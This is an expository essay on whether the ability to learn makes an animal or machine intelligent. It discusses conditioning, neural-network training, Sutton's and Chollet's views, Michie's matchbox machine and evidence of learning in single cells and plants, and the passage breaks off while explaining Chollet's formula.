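# Learning and intelligence: whether the ability to learn is enough to make an animal or a machine intelligent

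## What "learning" and "intelligence" mean

Learning is the process by which animals, people and some machines change as a result of what happens to them. Intelligence is harder to define, though most accounts mention reasoning, solving problems and coping with unfamiliar situations. People often associate the two in ordinary life, and teachers tend to call a child who learns quickly bright. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have disagreed for about a century over how closely learning and intelligence are connected. Two cases show how weak the connection can be.

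In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner put a hungry pigeon in a box with a lit plastic disc in one wall. When the bird pecked the disc, a tray of grain came within reach for about four seconds. Skinner reported in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) that one delivery of grain right after a peck was enough to make the bird peck more often, and that the pecking fell back to its old rate or lower when he disconnected the tray. Experience had changed the pigeon's behavior, but few people would call the bird clever for that reason.

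In May 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, over six games. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it won by brute force, with 32 processors calculating in parallel. The system had already worked out how to weigh the features of a position by analyzing thousands of master games, and a grandmaster then tuned its chess knowledge before the match, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. Deep Blue did not improve by playing, whereas Kasparov did learn from his games. In 1996 he lost the first game of a match against an earlier version. A member of the Deep Blue team told Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the loss showed him how strong the machine was, so he changed his strategy. He won that match. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, later told Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*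 that after years of construction all it could do was play chess.

### What counts as learning

Learning is a lasting change in what a system does or can do, caused by its own experience. This is one of many definitions. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collected more than 50 from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science, and several handbooks of learning leave the word undefined.

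"Lasting" excludes tiredness and passing moods. Skinner's pigeons easily meet this condition, since he got birds to resume pecking six years after their training. "Caused by its own experience" excludes growing up, ageing and injury. Barron and colleagues describe a person who sprains an ankle and walks more slowly afterwards. An event in the person's life has changed their behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they have learned to limp. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026) argue in *Learning* that learning requires a system to process information from its surroundings and to react differently to that information afterwards. On their account, the limp isn't learned because it comes from damage to the ankle and not from processing information. "Experience" in this sense doesn't imply awareness, so the word can apply to a machine.

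The definition includes "or can do" because learning may not show in behaviour. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may behave exactly as before until they are quizzed on it. Skinner preferred to identify learning with the change in behaviour itself, since an observer can record only behaviour. Lövdén and colleagues reply that a change in behaviour is only evidence of learning, and they identify learning with a change in the range of possible behaviour instead.

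Computer scientists often add the condition that performance must improve. Under Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, a program learns when its performance on some class of tasks, by some stated measure, gets better with experience. The broader definition doesn't require improvement, and there is good reason to leave that condition out, because animals can learn things that make them lose food.

### Three simple forms

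Habituation is a decrease in response to a repeated stimulus. The 2024 paper *Habituation as optimal filtering* calls it arguably the simplest and most ancient form of learning, and gives the example of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when touched, but less so after repeated touches. Contracting protects the cell but interrupts its feeding, so a *Stentor* that contracted at every ripple would go hungry. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when touched but reopens them in steady rain. Neither organism has nerve cells. Experimenters can distinguish habituation from fatigue by trying a different stimulus, which a habituated organism will still respond to but an exhausted one will not.

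In classical conditioning, a learner comes to treat one event as a sign of another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov discovered it while studying digestion. *The ontological status of behaviour* recounts that his dogs began to anticipate food when a neutral stimulus repeatedly accompanied feeding, a response known as the "psychic reflex". In the textbook version, described in *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a metronome sounds just before each meal, and the food arrives whether or not the dog salivates. After enough meals, the metronome alone makes the dog salivate.

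Learning by reward, or operant conditioning, differs on that point because the learner's own action brings the result. The standard example is Skinner's pigeon, which pecks for grain. A bird rewarded for only some of its pecks keeps pecking much longer after the grain stops than a bird rewarded for every peck. One bird had long been rewarded once per 900 pecks. After Skinner disconnected the food, it pecked 73,000 times in the next four and a half hours, or about four and a half pecks a second.

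Classical and operant conditioning together make up associative learning, which is learning through repeated pairing that one event predicts another or that an action brings a result. The two can be hard to separate. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reviews experiments in which a key lit up and grain followed whether or not the pigeon pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, most of them first doing so between trials 20 and 40. In a later experiment, pecking the key cancelled the grain. All ten birds that started under this rule began pecking anyway, and nine continued. So the bird in Skinner's box, pecking at a light that came before food, was probably learning in both ways at once. The birds whose pecks cancelled the grain had certainly learned something, but their behavior would not count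 as learning under Mitchell's definition if performance were measured by the grain they received.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes its input as numbers, multiplies and adds them as they pass through the connections, and produces an output. Training changes the weights until the outputs are good.

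The smallest possible network shows the steps. It has one weight, and its prediction is the input times that weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5, and in the training example the input is 2 and the correct answer is 3. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the error is 2. A larger weight would have come closer, so the training program raises the weight in proportion to the error and the input. With a factor of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and the weight becomes 0.9. The next prediction is 1.8 and the error is 1.2, so the program adds 0.24. The weight keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps towards 1.5, where the prediction is exactly right.

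A modern network goes through the same cycle with billions of weights and an enormous number of examples. For each weight, the program uses calculus to find the direction and size of change that would reduce the error. A change that improves the answer to one example may worsen the answer to another, so the weights end up as a compromise that works tolerably across all the examples and, with luck, on new inputs. A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text. It assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of a passage, and the error is large when it gave a low probability to the fragment that actually came next. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Part of this later training uses rewards to make high-scoring outputs more likely, which resembles the pigeon's learning fairly closely.

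Developers of most language models freeze the weights after training and before release, so answering questions does not change the model. Deep Blue likewise did not learn as it played. But people designed Deep Blue's method of play and fitted only its settings to master games, whereas a language model gets almost all its abilities from training.

A frozen model can still improve during use, in a way. Suppose a shop manager types in a dozen customer complaints, each labeled with a code from a scheme the manager has just invented, followed by a thirteenth with no code. A capable model will usually supply the right code, although the scheme was not in its training data. This improvement from examples in the model's input, with no change to its weights, is called in-context learning. The model loses the ability when the manager starts a new conversation without the examples.

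Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. It does not if learning requires weight changes, but Lövdén and colleagues regard that criterion as too narrow, since learning takes place in many kinds of system. The model in the example plainly does react differently because of information from its surroundings, but the change does not last. If learning must be "a lasting change", in-context learning is at best a borderline case, something like a person who can follow a rule only while it is written on the wall.

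### What psychologists mean by intelligence

Definitions of intelligence are no more settled than definitions of learning. In *Intelligence*, the 1996 report of an American Psychological Association task force, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues recall that two dozen prominent theorists who were asked to define intelligence gave two dozen somewhat different definitions. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, call this definition semi-facetious and object that it assumes the tests are perfect. It also cannot be applied to anything unable to take the tests.

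The definition closest to a common position is in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson and 51 co-signatories. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly, and learning from experience. Two of these seven abilities involve learning. A creature either can or cannot learn from experience, and the pigeon can, but learning quickly is a matter of degree. The statement adds that intelligence is more than book learning and reflects a broader capability for "making sense" of things.

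The statement's authority is open to doubt. It came out during a public quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, and its 25 points include claims about IQ and race that drew heavy criticism then and since. Gottfredson chose the experts herself and gave them no chance to revise the text. Of the 131 she invited, 100 replied in time, and 48 of those declined to sign. Only four of the 48, however, said they objected to the statement's conception of intelligence. Neisser and colleagues, who had the support of their entire task force, give a similar list of ways in which people differ: understanding complex ideas, adapting to the environment, learning from experience, reasoning, and overcoming obstacles "by taking thought".

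Both lists group several abilities under one name, and the justification is statistical. People who score high on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as defining words and completing patterns of shapes. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed such correlations in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, lay behind them. To estimate *g*, researchers collect many people's scores on many tests and suppose that each person has one hidden number that raises or lowers all of that person's scores. The hidden numbers that would best reproduce the correlations in the data are the estimates of *g*. Researchers attribute whatever *g* leaves unexplained to narrower abilities or to single tests.

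This shows that a common factor can summarise the scores, but not what that factor, *g*, is. Neisser and colleagues list interpretations that have little in common: a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, an ability for abstract reasoning, and the processing speed of nerve cells. *g* describes differences within a group that has taken the same tests, so it cannot be estimated for a *Stentor* or a chess computer on its own. The fact that some people have more of it than others doesn't show which kinds of system are intelligent at all.

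In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argues for related reasons that human-centred definitions work badly for comparing people with AI systems. Chen considers six candidates, including test scores, problem-solving, adaptation and learning efficiency, and settles on a version of the ability to predict. The method comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of a vague everyday word is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong, depending on how close it is to ordinary use, how exact and simple it is, and how many general laws it helps to state. Zoologists improved the word "fish" in this way when they excluded whales. The dispute over how learning relates to intelligence is partly about where to draw a boundary of this kind and partly about facts that experiments can settle.

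### Three questions

If learning is enough for intelligence, then *Stentor* is intelligent, and so is a network with one weight. Some people accept this and add that both have very little intelligence. Others say that only certain kinds of learning count, and they then need to explain what those kinds have that habituation and conditioning lack.

Whether learning is necessary for intelligence is a separate question. The review *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, from September 2026, makes learning and memory the basis of all intelligent behaviour, including artificial intelligence, and excludes what biologists used to call instinct. Deep Blue is a problem for this view. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, anticipated the difficulty in 1949. He wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that people generally hold that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine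 that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow their concept of it. Frozen models also show that the question can be read in two ways. It could mean that an intelligent system must be able to learn now, or only that its abilities must have come from learning at some time.

The remaining question is whether the ability to learn and intelligence are correlated. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this. Even in a species whose members could all learn and reason, the fastest learners might be the best reasoners, the worst, or no different from the rest. Finding out requires measurement, and the result may depend on whether researchers measure how fast an animal learns, how much it learns, or the range of things it can learn.

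Four views of intelligence have had serious defenders. On the first, intelligence is the ability to learn, as some of the researchers who published their definitions in an American journal in 1921 believed. On the second, it is the efficiency of learning, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it already knew. On the third, which centres on reasoning, learning supplies the material and intelligence lies in what a system can work out from it. On the fourth, the competence view, intelligence is what a system can do now, whether that ability came from learning, evolution or a programmer.

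## The view that intelligence is the ability to learn

The idea that learning marks out intelligent creatures goes back at least to George Romanes, a naturalist and friend of Charles Darwin. For his book *Animal Intelligence* (1882), Romanes collected reports of clever behaviour in animals, and he needed a test for telling which of them involved a mind. His test, quoted in Tufts University's *Animal Cognition*, was whether the organism learns "to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" through its own individual experience. If it does, Romanes reasoned, reflexes cannot explain the behaviour, because heredity cannot have prepared for changes in one animal during its lifetime. Inheritance alone may explain why a moth flies at every lamp, but not why a dog that burns its nose on a stove walks round it the next day.

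This reasoning has a gap, because heredity can supply the rule by which a dog's behaviour changes even though it cannot specify what a particular dog will learn. *Stentor*, the pond cell that stops contracting after repeated touches, inherits such a rule. The programmer of a one-weight network writes its rule out in full. So learning shows that a creature's behaviour depended on its experience, but it doesn't show whether anything more than inherited machinery was at work. Romanes offered learning only as outward evidence of mind, but about forty years later some psychologists made it the definition of intelligence.

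### The 1921 definitions

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked a group of psychologists, most of whom worked on mental tests, what they thought intelligence was. B. R. Buckingham answered that it was the ability to learn. Walter Dearborn called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Both phrases appear in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), a list of some 70 definitions compiled by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter. Woodrow's definition is the most demanding, since someone who had many skills but could not acquire more would not meet it.

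Other contributors disagreed. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thorndike defined intellect as the power to respond well, judged by the truth or factual accuracy of the response. His definition doesn't specify where that power comes from. Lewis Terman, who had adapted the French intelligence test for American schools, thought the important differences between people were in their ability to draw out meanings.

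Stephen Colvin of Brown University made the fullest argument for the learning view in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, where he wrote that intelligence is best seen as "equivalent to the capacity to learn". He thought "adaptability to environment" was too broad a definition because it would include the instincts of ants, bees and wasps. He also rejected "adaptability to new problems" as too narrow, since it left out animals that learn only by trial and error, which he thought should count as intelligent.

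Colvin then pointed out that intelligence tests included vocabulary questions and simple arithmetic, which take little ingenuity and which a child can pass by already having the knowledge. Such questions can measure intelligence only if the children have had much the same schooling, in which case those who know less must have learned less from the same opportunities. He concluded that testers had in practice accepted the definition of intelligence as the ability to learn, whatever they said in theory.

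This is one good explanation of why vocabulary tests work. Another is that a child who reasons well can guess what a new word means from the sentence around it, and so learns more words. Vocabulary would then be a sign of reasoning, which raises the score by helping the child learn. Colvin's answer was that sustained, logical thinking is itself a habit that people acquire by learning. If he is right, defining intelligence as learning plus reasoning counts learning twice.

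But intelligence could come from learning without being the ability to learn. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from both sides of the head of Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, though he could still pick up some manual skills with practice. He had lost most of what Dearborn and Woodrow were talking about, yet he could still reason, and two years after the surgery he scored 112 on an intelligence test, where the average is 100. A defender of the 1921 definitions can say that Molaison's intelligence was left over from the years when he could learn, but this departs from the definitions, which describe a capacity that a person has now.

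Colvin added that speed and efficiency of learning are related but far from identical. Several later writers, including the AI researcher François Chollet, defined intelligence by the efficiency of learning rather than by the ability to learn alone.

### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton is the best-known recent defender of a view like this one. He is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and adjusts them according to the rewards that follow. He explained his position in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcript in Patel, *Richard Sutton*). Sutton said that an animal lives through a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and that intelligence is using that stream to change one's actions and get more reward. In his view, everything the animal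 knows is a claim about the stream, such as what will happen if it does a certain thing, so it can check its knowledge against what happens next and correct it.

Squirrels learn without schooling. Sutton thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. Patel objected that no other animal has gone to the moon or made semiconductors, so the interesting part must be whatever sets people apart. His example was seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that no one could work it all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but denied that it mattered much, since copying builds on trial and error and on learning to predict, which people share with other animals.

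His claim is about how much of the research would be finished. It does not imply that a squirrel is nearly as clever as a person, or that all vertebrates other than humans are equally intelligent, as the psychologist Euan Macphail hypothesized. This forecast is hard to check, but the example of the seal hunter makes it doubtful, because the thin layer contains most of what people know.

Sutton used the same picture to argue against large language models, since nothing that happens to a frozen model changes it. Patel pointed out that a model can predict what a user is likely to say next if you ask it. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction in the sense that matters, because the model doesn't adjust when the user says something else. He also argued that the models have no goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next piece of text was a goal, and Sutton answered that predicting text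 has no effect on the world.

These objections are weaker than Sutton made them sound. A frozen model does adjust within a conversation, as the shop manager's complaint codes showed, and researchers have measured how much, but it does not keep the adjustment afterward. As for goals, developers now train models with rewards for correct answers. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that these had in some way been given the goal of finding a proof. He replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to computation and planning, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience.

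His better argument, which he calls the big world hypothesis, is that the world is too large and varied for a system's makers to give it everything it will need beforehand. A new employee becomes useful by learning what these particular clients like, rather than what clients like on average, and no training set could have contained that. A system that cannot go on learning will keep running into things its makers did not foresee. This is a reason to think that learning is necessary, but how much is needed depends on the task. Where the makers can foresee nearly everything, as in chess, a system that has stopped learning may do very well, as Deep Blue did.

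Sutton's official definition of intelligence is about achieving goals, not learning. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that he likes the definition given by John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name: intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton thinks learning is necessary to achieve goals in a big world. On those premises, a frozen model would have some intelligence if it has goals, in proportion to what it can get done. Sutton seems to have moved towards saying so. In a later podcast with Khurram Javed, his former student and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also complained about the phrase "continual learning", saying that all learning is continual and that people only recently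 needed a special word for it.

### Michie's matchboxes

Sutton's squirrel is an easy case for the learning view, because most people already think squirrels are fairly bright. Donald Michie's machine of 1961 is a much harder one. Michie, a British researcher, wanted to build a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He had no suitable computer, so he used about 300 matchboxes and called the result MENACE, for Machine Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

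Each box stood for one position that the machine could face on its turn, with rotations and mirror images of a position sharing a box. The boxes held coloured beads, one colour for each square where the machine could play. To make a move, Michie found the box for the current position, shook it, and put the machine's mark on the square matching the colour of the bead that rolled to the front. If the machine won the game, he returned each bead he had taken to its box along with three more of the same colour. After a draw he returned each bead with one more, and after a loss he kept the beads out.

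The opening box, for the empty board, has only three different moves if rotations and reflections are ignored: the centre, a corner or a side. Michie started with four beads for each, so the chance of opening in the centre was 4/12, or 33%. If the machine drew a centre bead and won, the box then held seven centre beads out of fifteen, and the chance rose to 47%. If it lost, the box held three out of eleven, and the chance fell to 27%. In general, if *n* of the *N* beads in a box are the chosen colour, the chance of drawing that colour goes from *n*/*N* to (*n* + 3)/(*N* + 3) after a win and to (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) after a loss.

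Boxes for later moves started with fewer beads. By the machine's fourth move, three squares are empty, and Michie gave each a single bead. The table compares these boxes with one that has been through many games.

| Box | Chance of the move before | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move, 4 of 12 beads | 33% | 47% | 38% | 27% |
| Fourth move, 1 of 3 beads | 33% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
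| Well-used box, 40 of 50 beads | 80% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

One loss is enough to rule out a fourth move permanently. This is sensible because a mistake just before the end is more likely to have caused the defeat than the choice of opening. A single result hardly matters in a well-used box, so the machine's play changes less as it gains experience. Michie played about 220 games against it. It began by playing at random, and by the end it was beating him in most games, partly because he had begun taking risks to avoid another draw.

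MENACE profits by experience, as Dearborn required. It also fits another definition in Legg and Hutter's list, from the AI researcher Roger Schank, that intelligence means getting better over time. It never stops learning from its stream of positions, moves and rewards. On the learning view, it therefore has a better claim to intelligence than Deep Blue, though hardly anyone would call a pile of matchboxes intelligent.

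In MENACE, what happens in one box has no effect on any other, so if the machine learns to block a threat along the top row, it has learned nothing about blocking one elsewhere on a different board. It generalises only across rotated positions, which Michie grouped himself. Sutton similarly complains that when modern neural networks generalise well, it is because researchers have fiddled with them until they did. MENACE also gives equal credit to every move in a won game, including blunders that the opponent failed to punish. With temporal difference learning, which Sutton invented, a chess program instead keeps a running estimate of its chances of winning. When it captures a piece, the estimate rises, and the rise immediately rewards the move that led to the capture.

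Sutton's complete agent has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model that predicts what each action will lead to. MENACE has only a policy, so Sutton could rank its intelligence very low without contradicting his view. But the ranking would then depend on the three missing parts rather than on the ability to learn, which MENACE has.

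### Learning without a brain

MENACE may be easy to dismiss because a person moved its beads, but living things that learn without a brain are a harder test of this view. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what happened when he repeatedly irritated *Stentor roeseli*, a relative of the species used in most recent experiments. The cell first bent away, then reversed the beating of the hairs around its mouth, then contracted, and finally let go of its anchor and left. Later researchers reported that they could not reproduce this, but they had used a different species, and a 2019 experiment with *S. roeseli* confirmed the sequence. It is still weak evidence of learning, because a cell can run through its defences while it is being irritated without keeping any lasting change afterwards.

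The evidence for habituation is much stronger. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes single cells from an animal's body that habituate independently to two kinds of stimulation. Simple exhaustion would not produce that pattern. *Stentor* also shows a kind of hidden memory. If experimenters tap a dish of cells until most stop contracting, then leave them alone for an hour or more, the cells recover their original response but lose it faster when the tapping resumes.

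Whether a single cell can form associations is a harder question, and it has long been disputed. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the largely forgotten work of Beatrice Gelber, who began training *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer that eats bacteria, around 1950 as a graduate student at Indiana University. Gelber dipped a wire into a drop of culture for 15 seconds at a time and coated it with bacteria on every third dip. Then she put in a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More clung than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Cells exposed only to a bare wire showed no such change, so familiarity with the wire could not be the reason. In later experiments, the effect lasted three hours when she spread the training out and disappeared when she crammed it together, as happens in bees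 and people.

Gelber's main critic, the psychologist Donald Jensen, thought her result came from bacteria left near the wire, which could attract cells without any learning. He found plenty of bacteria there. Gelber answered that she stirred the drop between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Two other researchers then reproduced her result, but it disappeared when they stirred vigorously after the last training trial, which they took as support for Jensen. Gershman and colleagues argue that the stirring spread the food everywhere, so the wire no longer told the cells where food was, and that animals also lose a conditioned response when the signal stops being informative. They conclude that Gelber did demonstrate conditioning.

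That seems too confident. The stirring result fits both explanations, and theirs came sixty years later. Moving trained cells to fresh fluid before the test would distinguish between the explanations, since leftover bacteria would stay behind but the cells would keep any memory.

A similar disagreement concerns a 1979 experiment in which *Paramecium* seemed to learn that a vibration meant an electric shock. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experimenters did not rule out that the shocks had made the cells jumpier in general. According to Gershman and colleagues, the experimenters did include a group that received vibrations and shocks at unrelated times and did not learn to avoid the vibration. If so, the objection is much weaker, and this experiment may be better evidence than Gelber's.

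Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes how Gershman's laboratory has since tried conditioning on *Stentor*. A device tapped the dish weakly, which made few cells contract, then strongly one second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over roughly the first ten pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, as if it had become a warning, but the response faded with further repetition. Gershman said the result surprised him. The response probably faded because the cells habituated to the taps, which would counteract any association.

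How *Stentor* does this is only partly clear. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that the cell habituates with molecular machinery like that in human neurons. But in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), drugs that block protein synthesis sped up habituation, the opposite of their effect in animals.

The evidence for learning in plants is weaker. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and for three days used the breeze from a fan to signal which arm would soon be lit. When the fan later blew without any light, about two-thirds of the seedlings grew towards the arm where, based on their training, the light should have appeared. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and with scorers who did not know how each plant had been trained, and found no effect. Gagliano's group replied that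 Markel's version was not a suitable test of associative learning. Until someone replicates the original result, it is weak evidence that plants can learn.

Reports of learning call for some caution even in animals with nervous systems. Psychologists in the 1950s reported conditioning flatworms, which have small brains, to expect a shock when a light came on. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports unsuccessful attempts to do this with old and new methods, including the use of ultraviolet light, which the worms sense well. In one test, 18 worms went through five blocks of training and responded no more often at the end than at the start.

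The oddest case comes from human cells in a dish. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) used two cell lines that had no working nerve connections, with an added gene that made the cells glow when a switch involved in animal memory turned on. They gave the cells pulses of a chemical that sets off the signals a neuron would receive during learning. Four pulses with gaps between them produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than the same treatment all at once, and blocking either of two proteins that neurons need for memory abolished the difference. So the benefit of spreading out study, a well-known feature of human memory, may come partly from chemistry that many kinds of cell share. However, the cells did not do anything differently in the ordinary sense, so whether a longer glow counts as "a change in what a system does"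 depends on how loosely one reads the phrase.

Habituation in *Stentor* is well established, and it is a form of learning. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn must therefore either call *Stentor* intelligent or explain why habituation doesn't count, however the disputes over Gelber and the peas are settled.

### A little intelligence everywhere

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and other researchers who study what they call basal cognition readily accept this result. They hold that memory and the pursuit of goals began in single cells, long before nerves existed, and that animal minds are elaborate versions of these old abilities. On their view, *Stentor* is a little intelligent, and it would be strange if it were not, since brains had to evolve from something.

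There are good reasons to take seriously the idea that single cells can learn. Gershman and colleagues list about a dozen molecules that play a part in animal memory and also exist in *Paramecium* or its relatives. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* makes the theoretical point that networks of chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation that a neural network can, so nothing in the nature of learning restricts it to brains. Dismissing the idea has also done harm. Gershman and colleagues think that researchers on both sides tended to find what they already believed, and Gershman told The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?* that the idea of learning in single cells still "doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

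A drawback of this view is that it makes the word "intelligent" apply very widely. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) cites studies of habituation in slime moulds and electronic components, and of learning-like behaviour in nickel oxide, a mineral. Anyone who calls *Stentor* slightly intelligent for ignoring taps will find it hard to deny the same of a piece of nickel oxide whose response also changes with repeated exposure. Chen illustrates the danger of departing too far from a word's ordinary meaning with a deliberately silly definition of intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. The definition is exact and easy to measure, but useless because it has no connection to what anyone meant by the word. Carnap did allow a new definition to depart a long way from ordinary usage if science gained by it, but it is not obvious what science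 gains here. Biologists can state everything they have found out about *Stentor* with the word "learning", and calling the cell slightly intelligent adds no prediction.

Saying that something has "a little" intelligence also requires a scale. MENACE can master a game, which no *Stentor* can do, but *Stentor* can feed itself and escape from predators. The definition alone gives no way to decide which is more intelligent.

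Levin has something like a scale of intelligence, but it isn't based on learning. He likes a definition that goes back to William James, that intelligence is reaching the same end by different means. In one of his favourite examples, his laboratory produced tadpoles with their eyes and jaws in the wrong places. Most still turned into frogs with fairly normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual paths until they were roughly where they belonged. No tadpole had done this before or learned how to do it. If that is intelligence, it is because the tadpoles reached the goal despite an obstacle, and a creature could have plenty of that ability without learning anything. Basal cognition therefore keeps the intuition that simple living things are somewhat intelligent, but does so by moving away from the view that intelligence is learning and towards the view that it is competence.

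### A richer kind of learning

The other solution is to say that only some learning counts. The most careful attempt to draw this line is in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), by the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka. They call the richer kind unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn about a combination of features, such as a blue flower with a particular scent, as distinct from blue things and scented things in general, even if the combination is completely new to it. It can connect events separated in time, and it can use one learned association as the basis for another, as a dog might learn that a light comes before the bell that comes before food. It can also quickly revise what it has learned when something good turns bad. The learning is called "unlimited" because the number of possible associations is far greater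 than any animal could learn in its life.

Ginsburg and Jablonka find this ability in most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. Honeybees have it, although Colvin used them as an example of nearly pure instinct. On present evidence, *Stentor* does not have it. In Gershman's experiment, the warning and the event it signalled were both taps, and the cell already contracted at either. MENACE comes a bit closer than one would expect, because each box responds to a combination of nine squares rather than to a single square. But it can respond only to the combinations Michie made boxes for, and it cannot connect one box with another or play a game he did not build it for.

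This criterion draws the line in a place that most people would find natural, and it can be tested with standard conditioning experiments. But it excludes the simple trial-and-error learners that Colvin insisted on including, so the view is no longer that the capacity to learn is intelligence. A bee differs from *Stentor* because it can bind features together, retain a trace of something that is over, and build on what it already knows. Someone who thinks that intelligence lies in reasoning can fairly say that these abilities are the beginnings of reasoning, and that learning is just where an experimenter can observe them.

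Ginsburg and Jablonka also designed their criterion for a different purpose, as a sign that an animal has some minimal form of consciousness. Using it to define intelligence would require a separate argument that intelligence and consciousness go together, and machines make that doubtful. An engineer could build a program that passed every item on the list, and many people would call it intelligent but not conscious.

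## The view that intelligence is how efficiently one learns

Donald Michie's matchbox machine needed about 220 games to become good at noughts and crosses. A child who has just heard the rules usually plays sensibly within a dozen games. Both can learn, so defining intelligence as the ability to learn does not distinguish them, but they differ in how much practice they need. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), gives a formula for intelligence based on this difference. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test went beyond what it had practised.

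### Why skill is not enough

We can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. They must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for Deep Blue, whose skill came from its engineers. The intelligence involved was theirs, and the program had none of it.

Training can raise the same problem, because data can give a machine skill just as programming can. Chollet's example is a program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores situations it has seen, each with a good response, and in a new situation it uses the response stored for the most similar old one. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game. It would be learning in the ordinary sense, but more recordings would only reduce the difference between a new situation and the most similar stored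 one.

Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character at the first attempt.

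This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from one skill, or from a few that the makers chose in advance. It is weaker when a system does well at thousands of tasks its makers never considered, because nobody can have prepared it for each task separately.

### The formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner, which he calls the intelligent system, from the skill program it produces during training, which is a fixed procedure for doing the task. The test then involves only the skill program. For example, the algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game is an intelligent system, and the frozen network is a skill program. A language model that works out a new coding scheme from a dozen examples fits both descriptions, since one learning process produced it and it now carries out another.

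The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is the average, over those tasks, of

*ω* × *θ* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value that the person measuring places on reaching it. Tasks that person doesn't value get an *ω* of zero, so a score is always relative to a chosen range of tasks.

The other three terms measure information by the length of computer programs. The complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but almost certainly none can produce the results of a million coin tosses. The solution is defined as the shortest program that does the task at level *θ*.

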